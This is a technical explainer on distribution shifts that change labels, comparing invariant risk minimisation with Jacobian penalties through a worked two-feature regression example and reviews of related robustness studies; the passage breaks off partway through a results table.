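# Invariant risk minimisation, causal invariance and Jacobian penalties under distribution shifts that change the label

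## What kinds of distribution shift change the label?

A machine-learning model learns from examples that each pair an input, such as a patient's record, with a label, such as the diagnosis. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. It is a common reason why a model that did well in testing does badly at another hospital, or at the same hospital a few years later.

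Researchers have developed two families of training methods to handle distribution shift. A Jacobian penalty is a training term that penalises the model for how much its output or representation changes when the input changes slightly, so that a little sensor noise has little effect on the prediction. Invariance methods, such as invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), compare training data from several sources and keep the relationships between input and label that hold in all of them.

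The family of methods that helps depends on what the shift does to the label. A Jacobian penalty assumes that small changes to the input don't change the correct answer, and it fails when they do. "The shift changes the label" can mean at least four things, and a method that helps with one may be useless against another.

### Basic terms

A loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse, such as the squared error, and a model's risk is its average loss. An environment is a source or condition of data collection, such as a clinic, a country or a year, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. The risk of a model f in environment e is R_e(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)], where the average is over that environment's inputs X and labels Y. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training, pools the data from all environments and looks for the model with the lowest average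 loss on the pool.

Pooling training data from different sources loses information about which features are dependable. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier for cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a model can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. The background is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in training through a relationship that can change at deployment. If pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference suggests that the link between background and animal is not dependable, but shuffling the two collections together removes that evidence.

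Many models consist of a representation, which turns the input into features, and a head, which turns those features into a prediction. The Jacobian of either part, or of the whole model, is the matrix of its partial derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one output changes with one input. For a linear model that predicts aX1 + bX2, the Jacobian is (a, b) for every input.

A structural equation model is a set of equations that define each variable as a function of its causes and noise. An intervention replaces one or more of those equations and leaves the others unchanged. Each intervention produces a new environment, so we can describe two datasets as differing in a particular mechanism as well as in their statistics.

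### Four shifts that go by the same name

**An edit to the input can change its correct label.** Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) formalise this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* with a labelling oracle, which gives every possible input its true label or marks it as unlabelable. In practice the oracle is a panel of people. The researchers turned an image of a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. When they edited images by hand, changing each pixel's brightness by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, people assigned the edited image a different digit 88% of the time. Such an edit can move an input from one class to another without changing the relationship between images and digits.

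**A spurious feature's relation to the label can change while each example keeps its label.** In a simple case, recolouring an image of a 3 leaves it a 3. But if red goes with low digits in the training data and with high digits at deployment, P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, has changed.

Medicine has many less artificial examples. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) discusses dermatologists who mark suspicious areas of skin, which leaves ink in the photographs. Clinics differ in how readily they mark skin. The ink has no effect on the biopsy result, but a model can learn to treat it as a sign of malignancy. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) uses the example of ordering a laboratory test, which predicts disease because doctors order tests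 for people they suspect are ill. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, and doctors test 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. Then 47% of tested patients are sick. If the hospital starts testing 80% of all patients, that figure drops to 10%, even though no patient's health has changed.

**Label shift** is a change in class proportions while the distribution of inputs within each class stays fixed, as when a disease is rarer in one city than in another but looks the same in both. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for any change in P(Y). Label shift also changes P(Y|X), because Bayes' rule makes P(Y|X) proportional to P(X|Y) times P(Y). Suppose 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a symptom. If 10% of the population has the disease, 47% of people with the symptom are sick. If only 1% has the disease, 7.5% of people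 with the symptom are sick.

**The rule that produces the label can change.** Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, calls this rule-induced concept shift. If a transaction-monitoring policy lowers its threshold for a suspicious payment from 5,000 units to 3,000, the correct label changes for stored payments between those amounts. The payment records and all other labels stay the same. Butler and colleagues give the example of sepsis, whose clinical criteria were revised from markers of inflammation to markers of organ dysfunction. Reddy and colleagues use the example of eligibility for food stamps, which depends on rules that differ between American states.

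Content moderation may be the clearest instance, because several rules can be in force at once. A policy for medical education permits nudity that a policy for families blocks. The test set in *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 265 images with varying policies. Of these images, 262 are labelled "pass" under some policies and "block" under others, so a model that is given only the image cannot get both labels right.

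| Shift | Input of a given example | Its correct label | Probability of the label given the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit across a class boundary | changes | changes | need not change |
| Spurious relation changes | changes in its spurious part | stays | changes |
| Class proportions change | stays | stays | usually changes |
| Labelling rule changes | stays | changes | changes |

As the last column shows, three of the four shifts change P(Y|X). Other shifts do too, so statistics alone are a poor way to diagnose which shift occurred. Reddy and colleagues focus on hidden confounders, which are unobserved causes of both the input and the label. When the distribution of a hidden confounder shifts, P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change together, even though every causal mechanism stays the same. In one of their simulations, Y rises with X within each environment but falls as X rises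 in a regression on the pooled data.

Butler and colleagues give the example of a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The investigators see that the input distributions differ and reweight the data to compensate, but this barely helps. The model fails because the two hospitals' monitoring equipment gives different readings for the same patient, and the remedy is to calibrate the equipment.

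Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, examined 172 pairs of distributions from 8 tabular datasets and found that shifts in P(Y|X) were the most common kind, although machine-learning research has concentrated on shifts in P(X). Their count does not separate changed spurious relations from changed rules or changed proportions, so it gives little evidence about which remedy would have worked.

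### The running example

A regression problem with two features, taken from Arjovsky and colleagues, is small enough to solve by hand and still shows how ERM goes wrong. Its structural equations are:

- X1 = Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance s
- Y = X1 + Gaussian noise with variance s
- X2 = Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

All the noise terms are independent. X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. The two training environments have s = 10 and s = 20. The task is to predict Y from X1 and X2 with a linear model aX1 + bX2 under squared error.

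The equations give the averages that least squares needs: E[X1²] = s, E[X1·X2] = s, E[X2²] = 2s + 1, E[X1·Y] = s and E[X2·Y] = 2s. Setting the derivatives of the expected squared error to zero yields

- s·a + s·b = s
- s·a + (2s + 1)·b = 2s

The upper equation gives a + b = 1. Subtracting it from the lower one leaves (s + 1)·b = s, so b = s/(s + 1) and a = 1/(s + 1). The best weights are therefore (1/11, 10/11) where s = 10 and (1/21, 20/21) where s = 20. ERM pools the two environments. With equal data from each, every average in the equations equals its value at s = 15, so the pooled solution is (1/16, 15/16).

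ERM thus puts nearly all its weight on the effect, X2, and almost none on the cause, X1. This minimises the mean squared error on the pooled data, because X2 is Y plus noise of variance 1, while X1 differs from Y by noise of variance 10 or 20. If N is the noise in Y and M is the noise in X2, the ERM predictor has an error of N/16 − 15M/16 and a mean squared error on the pooled data of (15 + 225)/256, or about 0.94. The causal predictor (1, 0), which uses only X1, has an error of N and a mean squared error of 15, sixteen times as large.

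The advantage of (1, 0) is its stability. A regression of Y on X1 alone gives a weight of exactly 1 in both environments. A regression on X2 alone gives 20/21 in one and 40/41 in the other, and the weights of the regression on both features also vary. These differences are small, but they are the only evidence in the training data that the relation between X2 and Y can change.

The ERM predictor's error is much larger in the reversed environment, where s = 10 and the equations for X1 and Y are unchanged, but X2 = −Y + M, where M is Gaussian noise with variance 1. The error is now (30/16)X1 + (31/16)N − (15/16)M, and its mean square is (900·10 + 961·10 + 225)/256 = 18,835/256, or about 73.6.

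| Predictor | Weights on (X1, X2) | Mean squared error, pooled training data | Mean squared error, reversed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | (1/16, 15/16) | 0.94 | 73.6 |
| Always zero | (0, 0) | 30 | 20 |
| Causal | (1, 0) | 15 | 10 |

ERM's error is more than three times that of a model that always predicts zero. The causal predictor does best of the three, but it is far from the best possible. Someone who knew about the reversal could use the weights (1/11, −10/11) and reduce the error to 0.91. X2 is still highly informative in the reversed environment, but a model that learned the old relationship gives it a weight with the wrong sign.

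### Keeping every label does not keep P(Y|X) fixed

The reversed environment does not change any example's label. We can produce it from the s = 10 training environment by flipping the sign of X2 in each example and leaving X1 and Y unchanged. This gives exactly the right distribution because the noise in X2 is symmetric around zero. Like recolouring a picture, the flip is a label-preserving change, meaning that it changes an example's input but not its correct label.

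*The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026) gives a formal version. Let C be the hidden state that matters for the label, Z the state that deployment may alter, and E the label noise. The input is a function of C and Z, and the label is a function of C and E. A deployment change is structurally label-preserving if it replaces Z and holds C and E fixed, so every example keeps its label. In the running example, C is X1, Z is X2, and E is the noise in Y.

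Rajput adds that this property "neither requires nor is implied by" a training-time P(Y|X) that stays constant as the input changes. Both claims are easy to check in the s = 10 environment, where the average label at a given input is (1/11)X1 + (10/11)X2.

The average training label at the input (0, 2.2) is 2. Flipping the sign of X2 moves an example from there to (0, −2.2), where the average is −2, but leaves the example's own label unchanged. Label preservation therefore does not require a constant P(Y|X). The average label at (0, 2.2) also changes between environments, from 2 in training to −2 in the reversed environment.

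For the other half, we raise X1 by 1 and lower X2 by 0.1. The first change raises the average label given X by 1/11 and the second lowers it by 1/11, so the average stays the same. The spread of labels around the average is the same everywhere, so the training-time P(Y|X) doesn't change either. But X1 is a cause of Y, so intervening to raise it by 1 raises the example's correct label by 1. A model therefore can't safely ignore this direction, even though P(Y|X) is constant along it.

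More data from the same environment would not reveal the mistake. A structural equation model with the arrows reversed, in which X2 causes Y and Y causes X1, produces the same Gaussian distribution, but in that model the edit to X1 would not change the label. Telling the two models apart requires knowledge of how the data arose or data from a second environment.

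## What does a Jacobian penalty protect against?

Someone who trains with a Jacobian penalty specifies which small changes to an input should not affect the prediction, information that the data lack. The penalty gives no guarantee about other changes.

### The general penalty

Training with a Jacobian penalty minimises

average loss + λ · E[Tr(J(X)ᵀ J(X) S)]

J(X) is the Jacobian at the input X, λ is the weight of the penalty, and Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The designer chooses the matrix S, which has one row and one column per input feature and determines which input directions the penalty affects.

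Suppose that deployment adds a small random displacement Δ to each input, independent of the input. To first order, the output moves by JΔ. The squared length of that movement is ΔᵀJᵀJΔ, which averages to Tr(JᵀJ · E[ΔΔᵀ]) over the displacements. So if S = E[ΔΔᵀ], the penalty is the mean squared movement of the output, which Rajput calls drift. This result is exact for a linear model, and for a nonlinear one the error shrinks at least as fast as the cube of the displacement's size.

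If S is the identity matrix, the penalty is isotropic and equals the sum of the squared entries of J. If S = vvᵀ for a unit vector v, the penalty is directional and equals |Jv|², the squared rate at which the output changes along v. It does not depend on how the output changes in directions perpendicular to v. In the running example, J = (a, b), so the isotropic penalty is a² + b² and the penalty on the X2 direction alone is b².

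J can be the Jacobian of the whole model or only of its representation. In the second case, halving every feature and making the head twice as steep to compensate cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing any prediction. A small penalty on the representation therefore guarantees stable predictions only if something also limits how steep the head is.

### Input noise as a penalty

Instead of computing Jacobians, one can add fresh random noise to the inputs during training. Bishop (1995) showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that, for small noise, this amounts to an isotropic penalty.

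Take a model f with one output, and add noise ξ whose components are independent with mean 0 and variance η². A Taylor expansion gives

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + g·ξ + ½ ξᵀHξ

where g is the gradient of f at x and H is its matrix of second derivatives. We then square the error f(x + ξ) − y, average over the noise and keep terms up to η². The terms that are linear in ξ average to zero, which leaves

(f(x) − y)² + η²|g|² + η²(f(x) − y)·Tr(H)

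The middle term is the isotropic penalty, with λ = η². The last term can be negative, but it is negligible near the optimum. Averaged over the labels that occur at x, its factor f(x) − y becomes f(x) − E[Y|x]. Without noise, the best f(x) is exactly E[Y|x], and small noise moves the best f(x) by an amount of order η², so the last term is of order η⁴. This argument requires a model flexible enough to represent E[Y|x] and noise small enough for the expansion to hold.

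For a linear model w·x the second derivatives are zero, so the expansion is exact at any noise level. Training with noise then minimises the squared error plus η²|w|². This is ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks all the weights towards zero. The calculation uses only the mean and variance of the noise, so the noise need not be Gaussian, though it usually is. If the noise has covariance matrix S instead of η² times the identity, the penalty becomes Tr(JᵀJS). Adding noise to a single feature therefore penalises sensitivity to that feature alone.

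### From tangent propagation to deep networks

Simard, Victorri and colleagues built a directional penalty for handwriting recognition in *Tangent Prop* (1991). A slightly rotated 3 is still a 3, so a classifier's output should not change as the image begins to rotate. Their method rotates the image by a tiny angle, subtracts the original and divides by the angle. The result is a tangent vector t, the direction in which the image starts to move through the space of all images. Training penalises |Jt|². Each image has its own t, so the matrix S = ttᵀ varies between images.

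The obvious alternative to a Jacobian penalty is to train on rotated copies. Simard and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small problem with one input and a target function that had three flat stretches. Tangent propagation reached stable performance after 1,300 passes through the data, compared with 8,000 for training on extra points. Penalties for several transformations also combine, so a network whose output has zero derivative under small horizontal and vertical shifts has zero derivative under small diagonal shifts too. But a large enough rotation can turn a 6 into a 9, and the guarantee is only local because a tangent vector describes only the start of the movement.

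Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, made the isotropic penalty fast enough to use with deep classifiers. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass through the network per class, which is slow with a thousand classes. They instead draw a random unit vector u in the output space and differentiate the number u·f(x). The squared length of that gradient, multiplied by the number of classes, equals the full penalty on average. One draw per example was enough in practice, and training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

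In Hoffman and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, the isotropic penalty reduced the size of the Jacobian from 32.9 to 1.1 and left accuracy on clean test images at about 99%. The network became more resistant to random pixel noise and to adversarial attacks, which search for small changes that cause errors. When they tested it on digits from another collection, USPS, accuracy rose only from 80.4% to 81.3%, which is within the margin of error, while ordinary weight decay reached 83.3%. A change of dataset involves larger and more structured differences than pixel noise, and a small Jacobian at the training images is little evidence of how the network will respond to them.

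Other versions penalise each layer separately. For example, *DREG* (2026) combines the size of each layer's weights with the slope of its activation function at the current input. Hoffman and colleagues warn that layer-wise penalties restrict a network more than a penalty on its overall Jacobian. A layer-wise penalty discourages large sensitivities in two layers even when they cancel out.

### Every direction that moves needs a penalty

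Rajput proves that, in a simple linear model, a larger λ does not compensate when the designer penalises some directions and the data shift in others at deployment.

Let v be the weights that the task alone would produce. In a linear-quadratic model, training a linear predictor with penalty matrix S minimises ½|w − v|² + λwᵀSw, where the first term is the task loss. The solution is w = (I + 2λS)⁻¹v. Let M = E[ΔΔᵀ] describe how inputs move at deployment, so that the drift is wᵀMw. By Rajput's coverage theorem, the drift tends to zero as λ grows, for every v in the span of the directions in which deployment moves, if and only if the penalised directions include all of those directions. The drift then falls in proportion to 1/λ²; otherwise, for some v, it stays above a positive value however large λ is.

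The proof is short. Because S is symmetric, we can rotate the axes so that S becomes diagonal, with entries μ1, μ2 and so on, none of them negative. Each weight is then

w_i = v_i / (1 + 2λμ_i)

As λ grows, the weight shrinks to zero if μ_i is positive and stays at v_i if μ_i is zero. In the limit, w is therefore the part of v that lies in the unpenalised directions. If deployment never moves along those directions, the drift is zero. Now suppose deployment does move along some unpenalised direction k, and let v be the component of k in the span of the moving directions. Part of this v remains after the penalty and still responds to deployment, so the drift stays above zero.

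An isotropic penalty (S = I) covers every direction. It shrinks every weight by the same factor, and drift falls by a factor of (1 + 2λ)² whatever M is. Rajput therefore recommends it as the default when nobody knows the directions. However, it also shrinks the weights on useful features. Knowing the directions avoids this and improves the result by a constant factor at large λ.

The theorem does not apply directly to deep networks, because its proof assumes a linear representation, a fixed head and the stylised quadratic loss. In a deep network, the Jacobian varies with the input, and training adjusts the representation and the head together. Rajput extends the isotropic result to networks whose Jacobian is nearly constant, but lists the general case, with directional penalties and ordinary gradient descent, as an open problem.

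### Experiments with known directions

Rajput tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, using a small convolutional network and five random seeds. The test images contained strong noise confined to 16 known directions. In the main experiment, Rajput replaced the penalty with a projection that removed chosen directions completely, which imitates an infinitely large λ. A separate experiment used the trainable penalty with λ = 2.

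| Directions treated | Accuracy with projection | Accuracy with trainable penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The true 16 | 75.8% | 64.6% |
| All equally (isotropic) | 65.5% | 61.6% |
| 16 wrong ones | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| None | 39.9% | 44.0% |

The projection results are in the order the theorem predicts, and removing the wrong directions helped little. The order stayed the same when Rajput estimated the 16 directions from noisy samples, although this was an easy estimation problem.

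The trainable penalty gives much weaker support. It beat ordinary training by a wide margin, but the choice of directions hardly mattered. Penalising the wrong directions worked as well as the isotropic penalty and came within three points of penalising the true ones. Sensitivity along the true noise directions fell to about a fifth of its original level in all three cases, whereas in the linear model a penalty on perpendicular directions would not have reduced it at all. The network's shared weights are probably responsible, since shrinking them to reduce sensitivity in one direction tends to reduce it in others. Raising λ as far as 128 did not reproduce the gap seen with projection.

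Rajput's other experiments gave mixed results. With a penalty on variable names, a model that detects duplicated code kept 94% of its clean accuracy when the variables were renamed, compared with 83% for ordinary training and 74% with a penalty on the informative parts of the code. But in speech recognition and in estimating depth from photographs, penalising the wrong directions worked slightly better than penalising the supposedly right ones.

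*Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) provides better evidence that direction matters for a trainable penalty. In the main test, a classifier had to identify five gases using 128 features from 16 chemical sensors that aged over three years. Landers estimated four directions of sensor drift from the first five batches of measurements, trained the classifier on the first two batches, and evaluated it on the last five without updating it.

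| Penalty | Deployment loss | Variance of loss across batches | Accuracy, averaged over gases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.65 | 58% |
| Four drift directions | 1.24 | 0.34 | 68% |
| Isotropic | 1.27 | 0.02 | 50% |
| Strong on the four, very weak on the rest | 0.99 | 0.18 | 66% |

Penalising random sets of four directions gave an average accuracy of 57%, no better than using no penalty. The isotropic penalty kept performance very steady over time, but below that of ordinary training. The mixed penalty had the lowest loss in the table, presumably because four estimated directions do not capture all of the drift. It weighted the remaining directions a thousandth as heavily as the main four, so a small penalty on them was enough.

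The protection from a Jacobian penalty depends on how accurately the penalised direction is estimated. In a two-feature simulation, Landers rotated this direction by 20 degrees from the true one, and the variance of the loss over time rose by a factor of 1.39. With a perpendicular direction, it rose by a factor of about 30.

Landers also identifies a part of the risk that no Jacobian penalty can control. Even if a model's output stays constant, its loss can change when inputs drift to a region where the label probabilities differ. In one simulation, the input drifted from 0 to 2. When P(Y|X) was the same everywhere, the directional penalty cut the variance of the loss from 0.0092 to nearly zero. When P(Y|X) rose steeply with X, the penalty still kept the output almost flat, but the variance of the loss was 0.0055.

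### Penalising one feature in the running example

The reversed environment flips X2 and leaves X1 alone, so all the movement is along X2. Suppose that someone knows this and adds the penalty λb² to least squares on the pooled data. The effect is the same as adding noise of variance λ to X2, which raises E[X2²] from 31 to 31 + λ. The equations for the best weights become

- 15a + 15b = 15
- 15a + (31 + λ)b = 30

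Their solution is a = (1 + λ)/(16 + λ) and b = 15/(16 + λ). As λ grows, the weights (a, b) tend to (1, 0), the causal predictor.

The weight on X1 rises from 1/16 to 1 even though the penalty does not apply to it. X1 and X2 carry overlapping information about Y, so least squares shifts weight to X1 as the penalty on X2 grows. Rajput's linear-quadratic model leaves out this refitting, so its weights would tend to (1/16, 0), which removes the drift but predicts Y badly.

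If the designer penalises X1 by mistake, the penalty is λa² and the weights tend to (0, 30/31), or about (0, 0.968).

| Penalised feature | λ | Weights on (X1, X2) | Mean squared error, pooled training data | Mean squared error, reversed environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (0.06, 0.94) | 0.94 | 73.6 |
| X2 | 14 | (0.5, 0.5) | 4.0 | 32.8 |
| X2 | 134 | (0.9, 0.1) | 12.2 | 12.5 |
| X2 | tends to infinity | (1, 0) | 15 | 10 |
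| X1 | tends to infinity | (0, 0.968) | 0.97 | 78.4 |

A designer who knows the spurious direction can therefore recover the causal predictor from pooled data, without environment labels. But the designer cannot learn from these data which feature to penalise or how strongly. Penalising the right feature raises the training error sixteenfold and penalising the wrong one raises it by 3%, so anyone who chose between them by error on held-out training data would choose the wrong one. Choosing λ the same way would set it to zero. Reducing the weight on X2 to 0.1 requires a large penalty of λ = 134, more than four times the variance of X2.

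Knowledge of which features are spurious has to come from elsewhere, such as an expert who knows how the data arose, or pairs of examples that differ only in the spurious feature. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) uses annotation masks that mark the irrelevant parts of each input, and penalises the model's gradient there. One of its tests adds a grey square to a corner of each MNIST image. The shade of the square encodes the digit in the training set but is random in the test set. A network with 96% test accuracy on ordinary MNIST reached only 55% on this version, because it had learned to rely on the square's shade. Penalising the gradient at the square corrected the problem.

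In a nonlinear network, however, a penalty at the training points can miss the dependence it is meant to remove. The training squares have only ten shades, one for each digit. The network's output could be constant near each shade, so that the penalty is zero, and still change from one answer to another between shades. A linear model can't do this because its gradient is the same everywhere.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) address this weakness in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*. They penalise the largest gradient within a chosen distance of each training point, where only the features marked as irrelevant vary. The exact maximum is intractable to compute for a large network, so they approximate it by random sampling, a gradient-based search or an upper bound. Across their experiments, this reduced test errors by about 20% compared with the best earlier methods that use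 annotations of irrelevant features, and annotating a fifth of the training examples was enough.

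## Why do Jacobian penalties fail when the label changes?

A Jacobian penalty can fail in two ways. If it penalises the model's response to a movement that changes the correct label, the model learns to ignore information it needs. If the movement runs along a spurious feature that predicts the label well in training, reducing the model's dependence on that feature raises the training loss, so the penalty removes only part of the dependence.

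### Losing signal

The running example shows the loss of signal. Suppose someone intervenes in a training environment and raises X1 by 1. Y rises by 1, and so does X2, because X2 is Y plus noise. The prediction aX1 + bX2 should therefore rise by 1, and with the ERM weights it does, since 1/16 + 15/16 = 1. An isotropic penalty λ(a² + b²) with λ = 100 shrinks the sum of the weights to 0.32, so the prediction rises by only 0.32.

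A classifier may keep its old answer even when people give the edited input a new label. Tramèr and colleagues call such an input an invariance-based adversarial example.

Networks can be insensitive to changes that alter the label even when they are trained without a Jacobian penalty. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that can also run backwards, from its final layer to an image. In that layer, 1,000 numbers determine the class probabilities, and the rest have no effect on them. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The image it produced looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. This network was about as accurate as standard ones of the time. A gradient-based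 search also found images of this kind for an ordinary network.

These edits could be of any size, which makes the test too easy, because any image that a model misclassifies then counts as an example. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) turned to small edits of MNIST digits. One of their examples is a classifier that first makes every pixel black or white, depending on whether its brightness exceeds 0.5. Few MNIST pixels are grey, so this step reduces accuracy only slightly, and it stops most small changes in brightness from affecting the classifier's output. But it can also make an image that people read as a 1 identical to another that they read as a 4, and the classifier must then give both the same label.

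### How often people and models disagreed

In the 2019 study, Jacobsen and colleagues also automated the search for small edits that change a digit's label. Tramèr and colleagues extended the study with larger brightness changes and edits made by hand. For each test image, a program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits and picked the one closest to the test image. It then moved the test image towards that target, either by changing a few pixels by any amount (about 26 of the 784, on average, in the successful cases) or by changing every pixel's brightness by at most 0.3 or 0.4.

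Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of which were unedited. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on the same new label. The success rate was 55% for few-pixel edits, 21% for brightness edits at 0.3 and 37% for brightness edits at 0.4. The researchers then compared an undefended network with five models designed to resist small perturbations, using only images whose label had changed for human viewers.

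| Edit | Undefended network agrees with people | Robust models agree with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| A few pixels | 80% | 27–58% |
| Brightness, up to 0.3 | 33% | 0–19% |
| Brightness, up to 0.4 | 51% | 8–27% |

Another model has been proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on MNIST under any brightness change of up to 0.4. The proof counts the original digit as the right answer. The model matched the labels people gave the edited images on 63% of the automated edits and 12% of those made by hand.

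The evidence is striking, but each percentage in the table rests on a few dozen digits at most, and the baseline is unstable. The 2019 version of the study gives the undefended network 54% on the few-pixel edits instead of 80%, while the figures for the five robust models are the same in both versions, so the researchers presumably replaced the undefended network. Two of the robust models do slightly better than 54%. A more convincing result is that, among otherwise similar models, those trained against larger perturbations agreed less with people.

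None of these models used a Jacobian penalty. Most of the defences are designed to keep the model's answer constant throughout a region around each image, whereas a Jacobian penalty discourages change only close to the training points. The results apply to Jacobian penalties to the extent that a small Jacobian keeps the answer constant over the same distances.

In one later attempt to fix this problem, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) retrains networks on such images with labels from people.

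### Why a weaker penalty is not enough

Reducing the penalty helps only partly, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its meaning. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and separately added random noise of the same total size to the original. An isotropic penalty treats the two edits alike, even though the first changes the label and the second is almost invisible.

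Their general argument starts from ε, the distance from an image to the nearest image with a different correct label. In most tasks, some images with the same label lie farther away than ε, such as the same digit shifted by a few pixels. If a model's answer stays constant out to a radius larger than ε, the model gets the nearest image of the other class wrong. No radius avoids both this error and the opposite one, because a model that is constant only within ε may get the shifted digit wrong.

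A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but finding one is as hard as the original task. If images with the same label were always closer together than images with different labels, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image.

Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal these failures, because standard datasets contain few of the inputs on which an insensitive model fails. For example, the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is a fairly good predictor of the digit 8, and it remains predictive after brightness changes of up to 0.4. A model can rely on such features and be both accurate and very stable on the test set. When Tramèr and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to training, the robust models agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

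### When the spurious feature helps in training

In the reversed environment no example's label changes, so a penalty on X2 would not remove any causal signal. The difficulty is that X2 is by far the better predictor in training. With an isotropic penalty λ(a² + b²), the least-squares equations for the pooled data become

- (15 + λ)a + 15b = 15
- 15a + (31 + λ)b = 30

Their solution is

- a = 15(1 + λ)/D
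- b = 15(15 + 2λ)/D

where D = λ² + 46λ + 240. At λ = 15, the weights are (0.208, 0.584).

In the reversed environment, the error of a predictor with weights (a, b) is (1 − a + b)X1 + (1 + b)N − bM. Its mean square is

10(1 − a + b)² + 10(1 + b)² + b²

which is about 44.4 for these weights.

| λ | Weights on (X1, X2) | Mean squared error, pooled training data | Mean squared error, reversed environment |
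|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.06, 0.94) | 0.94 | 73.6 |
| 15 | (0.21, 0.58) | 3.6 | 44.4 |
| 100 | (0.10, 0.22) | 16.2 | 27.3 |
| 1,000 | (0.01, 0.03) | 27.9 | 20.9 |
| tends to infinity | (0, 0) | 30 | 20 |

The penalty reduces the damage, but no value of λ brings the error below 20, which is the error of always predicting zero. To prove this, we multiply out the mean square:

20 + 20(2b − a) + 10(b − a)² + 11b²

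The squares cannot be negative, so the error can fall below 20 only if a is more than twice b. But the solution above gives

2b − a = 15(29 + 3λ)/D

which is positive for every λ ≥ 0. The error is therefore above 20 at every finite λ.

An isotropic penalty penalises weight on either feature equally, but X2 has twice the covariance with Y (30, against 15 for X1). As λ grows, the weights on X1 and X2, a and b, approach 15/λ and 30/λ, so the model still relies twice as heavily on the spurious feature when both weights are almost zero. The weight on X1 never exceeds 0.21. Rescaling both features to unit variance before training changes the penalty to λ(15a² + 31b²), but this does not help either, because 2b − a is still positive for every λ.

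This is consistent with Rajput's coverage theorem, by which an isotropic penalty removes all drift in the limit. The penalty does remove the drift here, but it also makes the predictions constant. A penalty on X2 alone instead approaches the causal predictor, which has an error of 10.

### A lower bound on sensitivity

Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, proves that ordinary training must stay sensitive to a spurious feature that improves its predictions. The input has two independent parts, a signal s and a nuisance n, whose components are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is

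y = w·s + ρ(v·n) + noise

where w and v are unit vectors and ρ is a positive number that sets how much the nuisance contributes. The proof has three steps.

1. The predictor with the lowest mean squared error is w·s + ρ(v·n). If the input moves along v, the prediction changes at rate ρ.
2. Split this predictor into a representation and a head, and let L be the steepest rate at which the head's output can change. If the representation moves at rate r, the prediction changes at a rate of at most L·r. So r must be at least ρ/L on average.
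3. Gaussian input noise with variance σ² in each direction therefore moves the representation by a mean squared distance of at least σ²ρ²/L², to first order.

A larger dataset or network does not lower this bound, though a steeper head does.

Rajput also calculates that the best predictor using only s has a mean squared error exactly ρ² higher than the best predictor that also uses the nuisance. In the running example, dropping X2 raises the error by about 14.1, which is why a penalty on X2 has to be so large before the weight on it becomes small.

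The theorem applies to models that minimise the task loss alone. A penalty can push the sensitivity below the bound if the designer accepts a higher training error. The proof also does not use the fact that n is a nuisance, so the same steps give a bound of σ²/L² for sensitivity to the signal. Ordinary training keeps every feature that improves its predictions, whether or not that feature will fail at deployment. For nonlinear models and other losses, Rajput offers only a scaling argument with unspecified constants. In a test on a small image classifier, the bound was hundreds of times lower than the movement Rajput measured.

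### A small Jacobian with a worse class layout

In the same image classifier, a small Jacobian did not bring a better representation. Rajput trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One version used adversarial training, learning from images that an attack algorithm had perturbed to cause errors. A second learned from copies of the images with Gaussian noise, and a third learned from the noisy copies with an approximate isotropic penalty on the representation.

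Rajput's class-layout score is the average distance between the representations of two images of the same class, divided by the average distance between class centres. A lower score means tighter and better separated classes. The accuracy figures are for a linear classifier that uses the network's last-layer features.

| Training | Size of Jacobian | Layout score, clean images | Layout score, noisy images | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, noisy images |
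|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.58 | 1.093 | 1.584 | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 1.353 | 1.461 | 67.3% | 63.8% |
| Noisy copies | 13.09 | 1.074 | 1.262 | 78.7% | 73.7% |
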